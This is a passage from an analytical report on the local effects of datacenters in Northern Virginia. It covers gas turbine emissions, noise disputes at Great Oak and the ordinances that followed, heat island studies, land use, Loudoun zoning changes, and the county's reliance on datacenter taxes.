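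The objection about emissions is weaker for particles than it looks, because DEQ had no tests of the turbines' PM2.5 emissions. In September 2024 it tested their exhaust for NOx, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds, and it had a few readings for sulfur dioxide. It calculated its figure of 38.4 tons of PM2.5 from the hours the turbines ran and the maximum rate the permit allows. Scaling the damages to 69% of the limit gives about $37 million to $68 million a year. That is a quarter to a third of the rescaled estimate for all datacenter generators in Virginia combined, although the two studies used different methods.

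DEQ also argued that PM2.5 at the nearest monitor fell after the turbines started, and that Loudoun is among the healthiest places in the state. Neither point is much evidence about the turbines' effects, because wildfire smoke had raised the earlier reading and a few more deaths a year wouldn't noticeably change a rich county's health ranking. Politico reported that DEQ moved quickly to defend the site, which former officials considered unusual. The study's sponsor is also a party to the dispute, because it campaigns against on-site gas plants.

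Vantage says it will shut the turbines down and connect to the grid as soon as it can. But datacenters wait years for a grid connection, so other companies have reason to copy the arrangement.

### Detecting turbines from space

Regulators and residents usually depend on a company's own records to learn how much its turbines emit. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative at a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that powers SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 datacenter across the state line in Memphis.

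The researchers used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every hour in daylight. A single image is too noisy to show most plumes, so they rotated two weeks of images to align the wind direction, averaged them, and subtracted the pollution from before the plant opened. They then calculated how much nitrogen dioxide was moving downwind, and corrected the result by comparing the method's estimates with exhaust monitor readings at seven other power plants.

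After February 2026, the plant emitted an average of about 870 kilograms of NOx an hour, 19 times the rate expected from its permit for permanent turbines with exhaust controls. The rate was higher because most of the turbines on site were temporary and lacked those controls.

The method wouldn't work for a site like VA2. Gauld and colleagues say they couldn't have detected the Southaven plant at its expected rate of 47 kilograms an hour, and VA2's turbines averaged about 3 kilograms an hour in 2025. Each TEMPO pixel also covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, and around Ashburn an area that size can contain dozens of datacenters and busy roads.

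Generators running during a regional outage would be a much larger source of pollution. At 4,248 MW, Loudoun's datacenters could emit about 27,000 kilograms of NOx an hour, about 30 times the Southaven average. TEMPO could probably detect that if the sky were clear, but its data couldn't show which buildings the pollution came from.

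## Noise at Great Oak and in Ashburn

Datacenter noise mainly affects people who live close by, who can hear it day and night because the servers always need cooling. The best-documented dispute is in Great Oak, a subdivision near Manassas in Prince William County. Residents began complaining in 2022, and the county's first noise rules written for a steady hum took effect in 2026. Loudoun County is still drafting its own.

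### The first complaints

Great Oak has 291 houses and is more than 30 years old. An Amazon Web Services campus on Tanner Way stands about 600 feet from the nearest homes. *AWS Data Center (Tanner Way) Impacts on Great Oak* (Browne, 2024), a resident's presentation, lists four one-story buildings with 424 exhaust fans and 88 backup diesel generators. Outside air enters through slatted wall openings called louvers, and the fans push the heated air out.

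Residents started hearing noise from the campus around April 2022. Potomac Local's *Amazon tones down its data center noise after residents sound the alarm* (2023) quotes a description of the sound as "a low-pitched roar topped with a tinny screech". Residents reported losing sleep and having migraines, according to WTOP's *Cutting through the noise* (2022). Potomac Local's *Protesters gather in Manassas to protest data center noise* (2022) reported that about 100 people protested outside an Amazon datacenter in August 2022.

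The county's 1989 noise ordinance limited sound in residential areas to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night. The night limit didn't apply to commercial heating and cooling equipment, so the fans had no numerical limit during those hours.

County supervisors suspended that exemption for a year in February 2023, according to Bristow Beat's *County Updates Noise Ordinance as 'First Step' to Quiet Data Centers*. They extended the suspension twice while staff worked on a permanent rule, the second time until February 2026, according to Potomac Local's *Prince William Supervisors Amend Noise Ordinance Extending Sunset Clause* (2025).

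### Decibels and weighting

The decibel (dB) scale compares sound energy in powers of ten:

difference in dB = 10 × log₁₀(energy of one sound ÷ energy of the other)

A sound 10 dB higher than another has ten times the energy, though most people hear it as about twice as loud. Doubling the energy adds 3 dB, so two identical fans together measure 3 dB higher than one.

People hear low frequencies less well than high ones. Sound meters allow for this with A-weighting, which subtracts decibels at low frequencies and gives a result in dBA. C-weighting subtracts much less, so a dBC reading picks up rumble that a dBA reading mostly leaves out. Walls and windows block high frequencies better than low ones. The last column of the table gives estimates for a wood-frame house with its windows open about two inches, from the *Prince William County Noise Ordinance Update* (2025) by Nelson Acoustics, the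 county's noise consultant.

| Frequency | A-weighting subtracts | C-weighting subtracts | The house blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 Hz | 39 dB | 3 dB | 11 dB |
| 63 Hz | 26 dB | 1 dB | 15 dB |
| 125 Hz | 16 dB | 0 dB | 19 dB |
| 250 Hz | 9 dB | 0 dB | 21 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 dB | 0 dB | 25 dB |

A 70 dB rumble at 31.5 Hz would measure only 31 dBA outdoors, far below the old night limit. Inside the house it would still be 59 dB, and the walls would have blocked much of the higher-pitched sound that might have masked it. Nelson Acoustics says that complaints about low-frequency noise typically come from people indoors, and that people can feel a window vibrate at about 66 dB if the frequency is near 25 Hz.

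The hum at Great Oak is somewhat higher in pitch than that. The frequency chart in *Great Oak Status* (Browne, 2025) marks peaks at 70, 112, 129, 177 and 274 Hz, along with tones at 752 and 1,367 Hz. A-weighting subtracts about 24 dB at 70 Hz but only about 8 dB at 274 Hz, and it hardly affects the two higher tones. A dBA reading there therefore understates the hum but still includes some of the datacenter's noise.

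### Why a legal hum draws complaints

The old ordinance suited noises that start and stop, such as parties. Nelson Acoustics used the day-night average sound level to show how much noise it allowed from a machine that runs constantly. This measure averages sound over time, adding 10 dB at night and, in Nelson's version, 5 dB on weekend days.

A constant hum of 55 dBA, the most the old night limit allowed, has a day-night level of 62. A three-hour party at 70 dBA every Saturday night would have about the same level averaged over the week, but police could stop it for exceeding the limit.

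Nelson Acoustics adds that a moderate amount of low-frequency sound would raise the effective level to 65. It considers anything above 55 incompatible with suburban homes. At 65, it forecasts that 40% of suburban residents would be "highly annoyed" by a new noise source, and 25% would still be highly annoyed after living with it for a long time. These are median forecasts based on how communities have responded to other noise, and nobody surveyed Great Oak to test them.

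Les Blomberg, director of the advocacy group Noise Pollution Clearinghouse, made the same point to the *Prince William Times*. Browne quotes him as saying that 55 to 65 dB is no louder than human conversation, but "it's like having a conversation with someone you don't want to have".

### Amazon's changes and the disputed readings

Amazon's early remedies included acoustical shrouds. It finished refitting the fans in August 2023, and Potomac Local reported that the work had cut the sound by 10 dB. Residents said more work was needed. In October 2024 Amazon finished adding baffles, which absorb or deflect sound, to the louvers.

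Between August 2023 and April 2024, 82 of 585 daytime noise readings in Great Oak (14%) and 212 of 412 nighttime readings (51%) still exceeded the limit, according to Prince William County's *AWS Data Center Update* (2024), a presentation to the county's datacenter advisory group.

These readings are consistent with Amazon's figure of a 10 dB cut. If half of the night readings exceeded 55 dBA, the median was about 55 dBA. Before a 10 dB cut it would have been about 65 dBA, so the new fans may have brought the campus from far above the limit to very near it.

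Each side's measurements had weaknesses. Browne's chart shows three Amazon sound studies of three days each, in September 2023, April 2024 and November 2024. None took place in June, July or August, when cooling fans usually work hardest. The Great Oak readings cover more than two years, at about four a day during the period above, but they include traffic noise, and county officials discounted them because they don't break the sound down by frequency. Browne replied that the county's own tests were "at best instantaneous" and that traffic had masked the hum, because the county tested between 4:30 and 5 a.m., when commuters and trucks were already on the road.

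The traffic problem is hard to avoid because a meter records every sound at once. To estimate the datacenter's part, an inspector has to subtract the background:

source = 10 × log₁₀(10^(total ÷ 10) − 10^)

Suppose the total is 56 dB and the background is 52 dB. The datacenter then contributes about 54 dB. If the two readings are no more than 3 dB apart, Nelson Acoustics considers the result too uncertain to enforce. Even then, residents may be able to hear the datacenter, because people can pick out a hum quieter than the traffic around it.

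The background level is also hard to measure because operators can't easily switch off a datacenter for a test, so the inspector usually has to measure a similar place nearby. In *The thousand-dollar line*, a commentary based on a review of 73 local noise rules in Virginia, Turner (2026) says no locality requires developers to measure the sound at a site before they build. Such a measurement would cost a few thousand dollars. It would become less useful as local traffic grew, but Great Oak has no comparable measurement from before the campus opened.

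### Prince William's new rules

The county hired Nelson Acoustics in September 2024 to work with the Data Center Ordinance Advisory Group, which included residents. The consultant proposed separate daytime and nighttime limits for nine frequency bands, from 31.5 to 8,000 Hz. It based them on engineering guidelines for residential areas and on measurements, with 5 dB added, from Prince William neighborhoods that datacenter noise didn't reach.

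A sound at the proposed limit in every frequency band would total 43 dBA at night and 48 dBA by day, 12 dBA less than the old ordinance allowed. Nelson Acoustics forecast that a new source at that level would highly annoy 15% of suburban residents, compared with 40% at the old limit. It warned that the limits wouldn't ensure silence. Because violations would be a crime, it had set them at the edge of what is compatible with suburban living.

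Residents also objected. In March 2025 Browne said an earlier draft was too complicated for police to enforce and could be challenged in court. He suggested dropping the frequency bands and setting lower dBA and dBC limits for all continuous and intermittent noise.

He also wanted a "noise budget", because limits on individual sites don't limit their combined sound. His map of the area shows 25 existing or planned datacenter buildings. Eight equally loud sources together measure 9 dB more than one, so eight sites that each met a 55 dB limit could produce 64 dB at the same house. He estimated that limits around Great Oak would have to fall by up to 9 dB to account for the combined sound.

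The supervisors passed a different version five to two in October 2025. In *Boddye's Noise Ordinance Revisions Offer Balance and Accountability*, its sponsor, Boddye, says it sets enforceable C-weighted limits and keeps the frequency bands for tracing the source of a noise. He argues that the advisory group's plan had the strictest limits in the nation, and that expensive, complex testing would have led to lawsuits and hurt hospitals and small businesses.

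The claim about strictness is partly right. Nelson Acoustics compared its proposal with rules in Illinois, Oregon, New Jersey and the Virginia town of Warrenton. At night, the proposal was the strictest of the five in the lowest frequency bands, which include the datacenter rumble, but Illinois and Warrenton were stricter in the highest bands.

Turner reports that the county also raised all 18 of the consultant's values by 6 dB and labeled them advisory. A 6 dB increase quadruples the sound energy. Nelson Acoustics had written that a change of about 5 dB is enough to significantly change a community's reaction, so the increase probably matters to neighbors. Turner also quotes a deputy county executive as writing that datacenter representatives "understand the ordinance won't impact their business".

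Switching to C-weighting is still an improvement for people who live with a hum, and it is close to what Browne asked for. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how low the limits should be.

The new rules took effect on May 1, 2026. Prince William County's *Steady Tonal Noise* says public works staff aim to measure the sound within 48 to 72 hours of a complaint, using professional meters that record A-weighted, C-weighted and narrow-band levels. Violators face rising civil fines, then misdemeanor charges if the noise continues. The county doesn't accept anonymous complaints.

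Staff are due to report on enforcement 6 to 12 months after the start date, according to Citizen Portal's *Prince William adopts new noise rules for data centers* (2025), an automated summary of the meeting. That period runs from November 2026 to May 2027. Their report should give the first evidence of whether the Tanner Way campus meets the new limits.

### JLARC's proposal and the turbines in Sterling

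JLARC's 2024 review treated noise as a problem for some people living near datacenters, even though the sound was generally too quiet to damage hearing. It proposed that the legislature explicitly allow localities to set maximum sound levels for datacenters using low-frequency measures, and to put the limits and their enforcement in zoning ordinances. *SB1046*, a Virginia Senate bill, would require any local noise ordinance to do both.

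A general noise ordinance takes effect after the operator has bought the fans and neighbors are hearing the noise. A zoning rule can require a developer to show, before construction, that the design will be quiet enough. It could probably also set a lower limit, since breaking it needn't be a crime. In January 2025 Prince William County (2025) listed the authority to enforce noise limits through zoning among the changes it wanted in state law.

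Loudoun's zoning ordinance limits noise but doesn't cover tonal noise, which is sound concentrated in a narrow range of frequencies. Turner found a September 2016 report in which staff estimated that regulating it would cost $1,000 for software and training. They warned that doing so might put Loudoun at a "competitive disadvantage" in attracting datacenters, and the county decided against it.

The omission mattered at the gas-powered Vantage campus in Sterling. Neighbors complained about the noise, but Turner says Loudoun has never issued a noise violation there. Vantage was working with outside engineers to reduce it, according to Development Docket (2026), a local news digest. The county has since required power plants at datacenters to get a special exception, which needs board approval. The change doesn't apply to Vantage, whose site plan the county approved in 2023.

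In November 2026, Loudoun County staff were drafting noise policies for datacenters and substations because the existing rules handle some low-frequency sounds poorly, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun County Reviews Zoning Updates for Data Center Noise Management* (2026). The county's 12-month delay on approvals is meant to allow time for this and other zoning work.

### The Ashburn sound readings

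*The Cloud Next Door*, a preliminary study by Ngata and colleagues, contains the two best-known research measurements of datacenter noise in Loudoun. It reports 22.3 dB in an Ashburn neighborhood two miles from a datacenter and 28.0 dB in a neighborhood 200 feet from one. The 5.7 dB difference is about 3.7 times the sound energy.

Both levels are implausibly low for outdoor air. The World Health Organization recommends less than 30 dBA inside a bedroom for sleep. Nelson Acoustics' night measurements in quiet parts of Prince William work out to about 38 dBA. If the Ashburn level were correct, the street beside the datacenter would have been 10 dB quieter than a typical neighborhood with no datacenter noise.

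The likely explanation is in the manual for the phone app the researchers used. The app comes from NIOSH, the federal institute that studies workplace safety, and it calculates how much noise a worker receives over a shift. The researchers reported its "TWA", or time-weighted average. The app adds up sound for as long as it runs, but then averages the total over eight hours. In effect, it treats the rest of the eight hours as silent:

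TWA = average level while running + 10 × log₁₀(minutes run ÷ 480)

For a five-minute recording, the second term is about −20 dB. The paper doesn't say how long the app ran, but the formula gives the actual levels for any given time:

| Time the app ran | Level two miles away | Level 200 feet away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 49 dBA | 55 dBA |
| 5 minutes | 42 dBA | 48 dBA |
| 15 minutes | 37 dBA | 43 dBA |
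| 1 hour | 31 dBA | 37 dBA |
| 8 hours | 22 dBA | 28 dBA |

A recording of about 5 to 15 minutes would give ordinary suburban levels at both places. The 5.7 dB difference would still be correct if the researchers ran the app for the same time at both. If they ran it 3.7 times as long beside the datacenter, for example 18.5 minutes instead of 5, the longer recording could account for the entire difference.

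The app was also a poor choice. Its time-weighted average is always in dBA, which gives less weight to low frequencies, including the hum that the researchers thought they were measuring. In NIOSH's laboratory tests, the app was accurate between 65 and 95 dB, a range well above the level of a quiet street. The institute says it didn't design the app for environmental noise limits.

Even accurate readings at two places couldn't separate the datacenter's sound from that of roads and aircraft. Two readings also can't establish the study's claim that noise was "consistently higher" near datacenters.

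In his slides, Browne proposed a better design. Meters would record for three to five days, including a weekend, indoors at one house and outdoors at another, and then the houses would swap. The meters would log dBC and separate frequency bands while residents rated how loud and annoying the noise seemed. Recording on similar streets without a datacenter would help distinguish datacenter noise from traffic noise.

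### Sleep, health and house prices

The evidence that the noise harms sleep or health in these neighborhoods is mainly residents' testimony, which has been consistent over several years. Potomac Local's *Data Center Noise Still Shakes Homes in Great Oak* (2025) reported that residents told supervisors in June 2025, nearly two years after Amazon refitted the fans, that the noise still shook their homes. Such testimony is good evidence that the noise bothers people, but it can't show how many neighbors lose sleep, or how many would have slept badly anyway, because the people who come to a hearing are usually the most affected.

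Browne's slides also cite a review of observational studies of low-frequency noise, and state that depression and mental dysfunction are 3% to 5% more common among people exposed to it. The figure can't be used to estimate illness in Great Oak, because the review covers the general population and many sources of sound, and because annoyance can affect both people's health and how they describe the noise.

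JLARC found no sign in its interviews that datacenters lower nearby house prices, but interviews are weak evidence without sales data. Prices rose across the region as the industry grew, so a house beside a datacenter could gain value every year and still be worth less than it would be elsewhere.

Great Oak alone has too few home sales to show whether nearby datacenters lower prices. If one house in twenty sells each year, about 15 sell, too few to distinguish a price drop of a few percent from differences in kitchens and lot sizes. A convincing study would follow repeat sales of the same houses around many campuses and compare them with similar houses farther away. It would have to include sales from before each campus was approved, since buyers may react to the plans years before the noise starts.

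## Land conversion, surface heat and zoning in eastern Loudoun

Loudoun's datacenters had about 5 million square feet of floor space in 2012 and now have 43 million to 51 million, depending on the estimate. Most are in the county's eastern suburbs, where they compete for land with homes and other businesses. Satellite images show that the ground and roofs around Ashburn have become hotter, but nobody has published air measurements showing how much the datacenters warm the neighborhoods. The county stopped approving datacenters automatically in 2025 and paused applications in November 2026, although it relies heavily on datacenter taxes.

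### How much land the datacenters take

The best record of the early growth is a land study by Loudoun County (2022), which hired the engineering firm Arup to rate parcels for suitability. The later figures come from Rizer's slides and Murph's article.

| Date | Datacenter floor area in Loudoun | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5 million sq ft | Loudoun County |
| Start of 2019 | 14.7 million sq ft | Loudoun County |
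| End of 2019 | 23.5 million sq ft | Loudoun County |
| 2021 | over 26 million sq ft | Loudoun County |
| September 2025 | 43 million sq ft | Rizer |
| Autumn 2026 | about 51 million sq ft | Murph |

Floor area grew 60% in 2019 but only about 10% over the next two years, so part of the 2019 jump may come from a change in how the county counted it.

Floor area is also a poor measure of land use. Loudoun's 51 million square feet would cover about 1,170 acres if it were all on a single story, but a datacenter site also needs room for generators, a substation, parking and stormwater ponds. If the floor area ratio (a building's floor area divided by the area of its lot) is between 0.3 and 0.6, which is plausible for suburban buildings of one to three stories, Loudoun's datacenter sites cover roughly 2,000 to 3,900 acres, or about 1% of the county.

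Datacenters also take up land beyond their own sites, mostly for power. Loudoun County estimated that a new datacenter along much of Route 7 would need several miles of transmission line in a strip at least 100 feet wide, or about 12 acres per mile. Owners can still farm under the wires, but they can't build houses or grow tall trees there.

### What the land was before

Eastern Loudoun was mostly dairy farms until the suburbs of Washington reached it in the late twentieth century. Datacenter companies often took over developed sites, including AOL's old campus and empty office buildings. Others built on land that the county had already zoned for office parks and industry.

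By 2022 companies had built on or bought almost every site that was easy to develop, according to Loudoun County. They then turned to land the county had planned for other uses. County staff proposed allowing more than 56 million square feet of datacenters in Dulles Cloud South, their name for an area south of Dulles Airport. The county had planned large-lot housing there, with 50% to 70% of the land left open, so this is a rare case where the alternative to datacenters is on record.

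No published land-cover study shows how much farmland or forest the datacenters replaced. The standard satellite-based national maps classify ground by what covers it, so a datacenter and a warehouse both count as developed land. A review by Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid found that most research on datacenter land use measures only the size of the buildings or sites. A student project, thorniecodes' *GEOG 580*, maps changes in Loudoun's land cover and surface temperature between 2014 and 2024, but it covers urban growth as well as datacenters. The University of Virginia has announced a project on Loudoun that will include land use.

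The missing study wouldn't be hard to do. Loudoun has parcel boundaries and building-permit dates for its datacenters, which Arup used to find more than 90 datacenter parcels. Researchers could look up what covered each parcel the year before construction, then do the same for parcels developed for houses and warehouses. That would show what the datacenters replaced and whether they replaced more trees and fields than other development did.

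Paving also increases runoff. An inch of rain on an acre is about 27,000 gallons. Nearly all of it runs off a roof or asphalt, while a field or forest soaks up much of it. State rules require developers to slow this runoff with ponds and similar structures. Warehouses and shopping centers cause runoff too, so the amount due to datacenters again depends on what builders would otherwise have put on the land.

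### Homes and land prices

JLARC found that about a third of Virginia's datacenters are near residential areas. In Loudoun, this is partly because two sets of county rules conflict. The general plan, last rewritten in 2019, describes what the county wants in each area, but the zoning ordinance determines what an owner may build. The ordinance dated from 1993, before most datacenters existed, and it allowed them by right on some land that the new plan set aside for neighborhoods and mixed-use centers. In 2022 county staff wrote that they couldn't stop by-right datacenters along Route 7 under the existing rules, even though the area didn't have enough power lines.

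Datacenter land in eastern Loudoun sells for about $2 million to $3 million an acre, roughly ten times what developers pay in places farther from the cluster. Datacenter companies can afford this because land is a small part of their costs. At a floor area ratio of 0.4, an acre holds a building of about 17,400 square feet. At 150 watts per square foot, the average for Prince William's turnkey buildings, a datacenter that size would have 2.6 MW of capacity. Construction commonly costs $10 million or more per megawatt, so the building would cost at least $26 million and the land would add about a tenth. An ordinary industrial building of the same size might cost $2.6 million, so paying the same price for land would roughly double the cost of the project.

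Loudoun County reported that construction of "flex" buildings, which small companies use for offices, workshops and storage, had fallen behind the county's growth because datacenter companies were paying so much for land. County staff therefore wanted to protect one business park near Route 7. High land prices also made it harder for the county to attract other industries that would reduce its dependence on datacenters.

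### The "data heat island" study

Cities are usually warmer than the countryside around them, an effect known as the urban heat island. Roofs and roads absorb sunlight, there are fewer plants to cool the air by evaporation, and vehicles and buildings give off heat. In *The data heat island effect* (March 2026), Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues reported that datacenters produce a similar effect on their own.

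They used NASA satellite measurements of surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-meter squares. From a database of more than 11,000 datacenters worldwide, they selected 8,472 outside dense urban areas, so that factories and traffic would have less influence. After removing seasonal changes, they compared the temperature at each site in its opening month with the average before it opened:

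temperature rise = opening month − average of the previous k months

In the main analysis, k was 60 months, or five years. The average rise was 2.07°C, and individual sites ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. The researchers found an average rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometers away and some effect up to 10 kilometers. They estimated that 343 million people live within that distance of the datacenters. Their three regional examples are in Mexico, Spain and Brazil, and they give no separate result for Virginia.

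In Judge (2026), *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, a datacenter industry body, objects that the paper calls the sites large AI datacenters when most are not. They are typically 10 to 20 MW, and many predate the AI boom. Judge argues that concrete roofs and parking lots alone could explain the rise. The researchers didn't compare the datacenters with warehouses or other new buildings on similar land, so their method can't rule this out.

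A 20 MW datacenter also gives off too little heat to keep everything within 4.5 kilometers 1°C warmer. A circle of that radius covers about 64 square kilometers, and the datacenter's heat, spread evenly over it, is about 0.3 watts per square meter (W/m²). A surface that warms by 1°C gives off roughly 6 W/m² more infrared radiation, so the datacenter supplies about a twentieth of the heat needed. The true share would be lower still, because wind carries much of the heat away.

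The timing of the measured warming fits neither roofs and paving nor waste heat as the cause. Temperatures in the opening month averaged 2.03°C higher than in the previous year and 2.12°C higher than in the previous ten years. Builders clear the land and finish the roof months before a datacenter opens, so if roofs and paving had caused the warming, the rise over the previous year should have been much smaller than the rise over the previous ten. If waste heat had caused it, temperatures should have climbed over several years as tenants installed their servers. The sudden jump in the opening month suggests a problem in the data or the processing, so the 2°C figure is not a reliable estimate of what datacenters do to local temperatures, in Ashburn or elsewhere.

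### Surface temperature and air temperature

A satellite measures infrared radiation from the surfaces it can see, such as roofs, roads and treetops. People feel the air around them as well as the sun and radiation from nearby surfaces. On a sunny afternoon when the air is 32°C, a dark roof can be above 60°C while a grass field is only a few degrees warmer than the air. Replacing the field with the roof would add tens of degrees to the satellite reading for that spot but would warm the air in the next street much less. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes the general case against using such readings to judge how dangerous heat is to people.

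Satellites are also badly suited to detecting waste heat from datacenters. To measure the ground, their sensors use wavelengths at which air is mostly transparent, so a plume of hot air from rooftop fans barely shows up unless it warms a surface. A datacenter with a white roof can look cool from above even while its fans are heating the neighborhood.

In *The Heat Price of Big Data*, Zhang (2025) used Landsat 8 satellite images and machine learning to estimate temperatures in Ashburn in finer detail. The study found a significant increase in surface temperature, particularly near datacenters. The result is believable because builders replaced fields and trees with large roofs and parking lots. The study shows that development made the surfaces hotter, but it doesn't separate the effect of the servers from the effect of the buildings.

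### How much heat Ashburn releases

Ashburn covers about 40 square kilometers, so each 1,000 MW of datacenter load there releases an average of 25 W/m² of heat. That is about a seventh of the sunlight reaching the ground in Northern Virginia, which averages about 175 W/m² over the year, including nights. The Loudoun cluster's recent peak of 4,248 MW would release 106 W/m² if all of it were in Ashburn, but some of it is elsewhere.

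How much this warms the air depends on the wind and on how high the heat mixes. A simple estimate treats the air over Ashburn as a box, with wind blowing in one side and out the other:

warming (°C) = heat (W/m²) × distance across (m) ÷ (1,200 × mixing height (m) × wind speed (m/s))

The 1,200 is the number of joules needed to warm a cubic meter of air by 1°C. Ashburn is about 6,300 meters across if treated as a square. The table assumes heat mixes up to 1,000 meters on a sunny afternoon with a 4-meter-per-second wind, and up to 100 meters on a calm night with a 2-meter-per-second wind.

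| Datacenter load in Ashburn | Heat released | Warming, sunny afternoon | Warming, calm night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 25 W/m² | 0.03°C | 0.7°C |
| 2,500 MW | 63 W/m² | 0.08°C | 1.6°C |
| 4,248 MW | 106 W/m² | 0.14°C | 2.8°C |

The nighttime figures are probably too high. Fans blow the hot exhaust upward and it keeps rising, so some of the heat escapes the shallow layer near the ground. Datacenters that evaporate water also release much of their heat in vapor, which makes the air more humid but barely warms it nearby. Even so, the estimate suggests that any warming across Ashburn is negligible on summer afternoons and could be noticeable on still nights, when people need cooler air to sleep.

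### The Phoenix measurements

Arizona State University researchers made the first direct measurements of air temperature upwind and downwind of datacenters, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). They studied four datacenters near Phoenix that release heat through air-cooled condensers. The exhaust was 14°F to 25°F (8°C to 14°C) hotter than the air around the condensers, Construction Dive reported. It warmed neighborhoods a third of a mile away by 1.3°F to 4°F (0.7°C to 2.2°C).

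This design is much stronger than the satellite comparison because it includes the air temperature upwind, before the air reaches the datacenter. It also measures the heat people feel. For homes directly downwind, the results make Judge's conclusion that waste heat contributes little to local warming hard to accept, but they don't support the claim of warming 10 kilometers away. Four sites in a desert city are a small sample. David Sailor, who led the study, expects to find larger effects in other weather conditions.

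Nobody has published a similar study of Ashburn, where one would be harder to do. Air that reaches one datacenter has often just passed over several others, so a temperature reading taken just upwind would already include some of their heat. Researchers would have to measure the air before it reached the cluster and again after it had passed over the datacenters, then compare the warming with that across a similar suburb without datacenters.

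### The end of by-right approval

By-right approval had helped the cluster grow quickly, and the county restricted it in stages. In September 2022 the Board of Supervisors directed staff to draft location limits and design standards for datacenters, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' summary, *Loudoun County, Virginia, Board Revises Data Center Policies and Regulations* (2022). The largest change came on March 18, 2025, when the board voted 7 to 2 to end by-right approval, according to the firm's *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*.

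Datacenters now need a special exception in the industrial zones where Loudoun County used to approve them automatically. A special exception requires a staff review, public hearings before the planning commission and the board, and a vote by the board, which can refuse or attach conditions. According to the county's *Phase 1* page, the board also changed the general plan to make datacenters a conditional use, which the county considers case by case.

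The change also strengthened the county's position in court. Virginia judges generally uphold a board's zoning decision if reasonable people could disagree about it, but staff can't lawfully refuse a by-right project just because neighbors dislike it.

The board exempted applications submitted before February 12, 2025, if the projects met a 500-foot distance requirement. The exemption had a legal purpose, because a Virginia owner who has received a significant approval and spent heavily in reliance on it can acquire a vested right to build under the old rules. Companies that had paid millions of dollars an acre for by-right land had a strong argument that the county shouldn't change the rules afterward.

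### The exempt projects and Amazon's withdrawal

By September 2026, 23 exempt projects were still unbuilt. Supervisors Juli Briskman and Laura Tekrony wanted them to go through the same hearings and board votes as new projects, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. A resolution before the board on September 1 would have set an expiration date for the exemptions. Fearing lawsuits, board members postponed the vote and asked the county attorney for a legal opinion, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*.

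The delay matters because the effect of the 2025 change on land use over the next few years depends on these projects. If all 23 go ahead, the county will keep gaining datacenters that no board voted on individually. If the board ends the exemptions, it might have to defend that decision against companies that have already bought land and paid engineers.

In October 2026, Amazon dropped one of the most disputed proposals, its plans for datacenters on the former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, according to *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus* (Alnwick, 2026). Residents and elected officials had fought the project, and its withdrawal spared both sides a long legal battle. The land may still be developed for another use.

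### The November 2026 pause

On July 22, 2026, the supervisors voted 6 to 1 to have staff study a pause on all datacenter applications, including those for substations, while the county finished rewriting its standards. w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026) reports that Briskman, who proposed it, called datacenters an increasingly important part of the local economy but objected to their "unchecked sprawl". States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026) quotes a supervisor as saying residents had been "begging us to do something about the unchecked growth of data centers".

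The rewrite is the second phase of the zoning work that began with the 2025 vote. It covers how datacenters, substations and backup power affect neighboring land, and will give the board standards for deciding on special exceptions. Without a pause, companies could rush to submit applications before the stricter standards took effect.

The county attorney, Leo Rogers, warned that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). He cited Virginia Beach, which once delayed building permits because of its water supply. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, which gives local governments only the powers the state grants them, so a county needs a legal basis for refusing to process applications. Maryland has different rules, and several localities there also paused or limited datacenters that summer.

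The board approved a pause on November 17, but reports differ on its length. *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026), published that night, gives 10 months. Three later reports give 12 months. They are Cornfield, ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), which is a Russian summary of a Datacenter Dynamics article, and EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026). Twelve months is better supported, but the later reports may not be independent of one another. Both figures could be right if 12 months is a maximum and the board expects to finish sooner. Only the text of the county's resolution can confirm the length.

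A 10-month pause would last until September 2027 and a 12-month pause until November, so either leaves room for the zoning work to run late. In Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan*, the project manager expected to finish in late 2026 but warned that any delay could push the work into 2027. By July the county expected to finish in the spring of 2027.

The pause will have little effect on the landscape while it lasts, because Loudoun already had 117 datacenters in the pipeline at the end of 2025, by Janney's count. Its effect on the exempt projects depends on whether it covers site plans, which by-right projects need approved before they can start construction. The July proposal covered site plans. A pause limited to new special exceptions would let the exempt projects continue.

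Two companies sued Loudoun County and its supervisors in early December over the denial of separate applications related to datacenters, one of which was for a substation (Key, 2026, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*). Because the suits concern individual denials, they may not decide whether the pause is legal.

### Dependence on datacenter taxes

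Loudoun County estimated that datacenters brought in $148 million in local taxes in 2016 and $432 million in 2020, and expected more than $500 million in fiscal 2022. The 2020 figure is about $18 per square foot of datacenter space. At that rate, the 56 million square feet proposed for Dulles Cloud South would bring in about $1 billion a year, which is what county staff projected.

By Rizer's figure, datacenters provide 38% of General Fund revenue, so without them the county would need about 61% more from everyone else to keep the same budget. Homeowners benefit from lower tax rates and better-funded schools and parks, so those who object to the buildings also have a financial interest in them. In the February 2022 study, staff also made the industry's case that datacenters have relatively little effect on neighbors compared with other industrial buildings. They wrote this about two months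 before residents of Great Oak in Prince William began hearing the hum.

Most of the financial risk comes from the servers. Their taxable value falls quickly with age, so the county's revenue depends on companies continually buying new ones. If companies kept their servers for six years instead of four, revenue could fall even though every datacenter stayed open. Revenue could also fall if one of the largest cloud companies moved its newest machines to Texas. The county can't control either decision through zoning.

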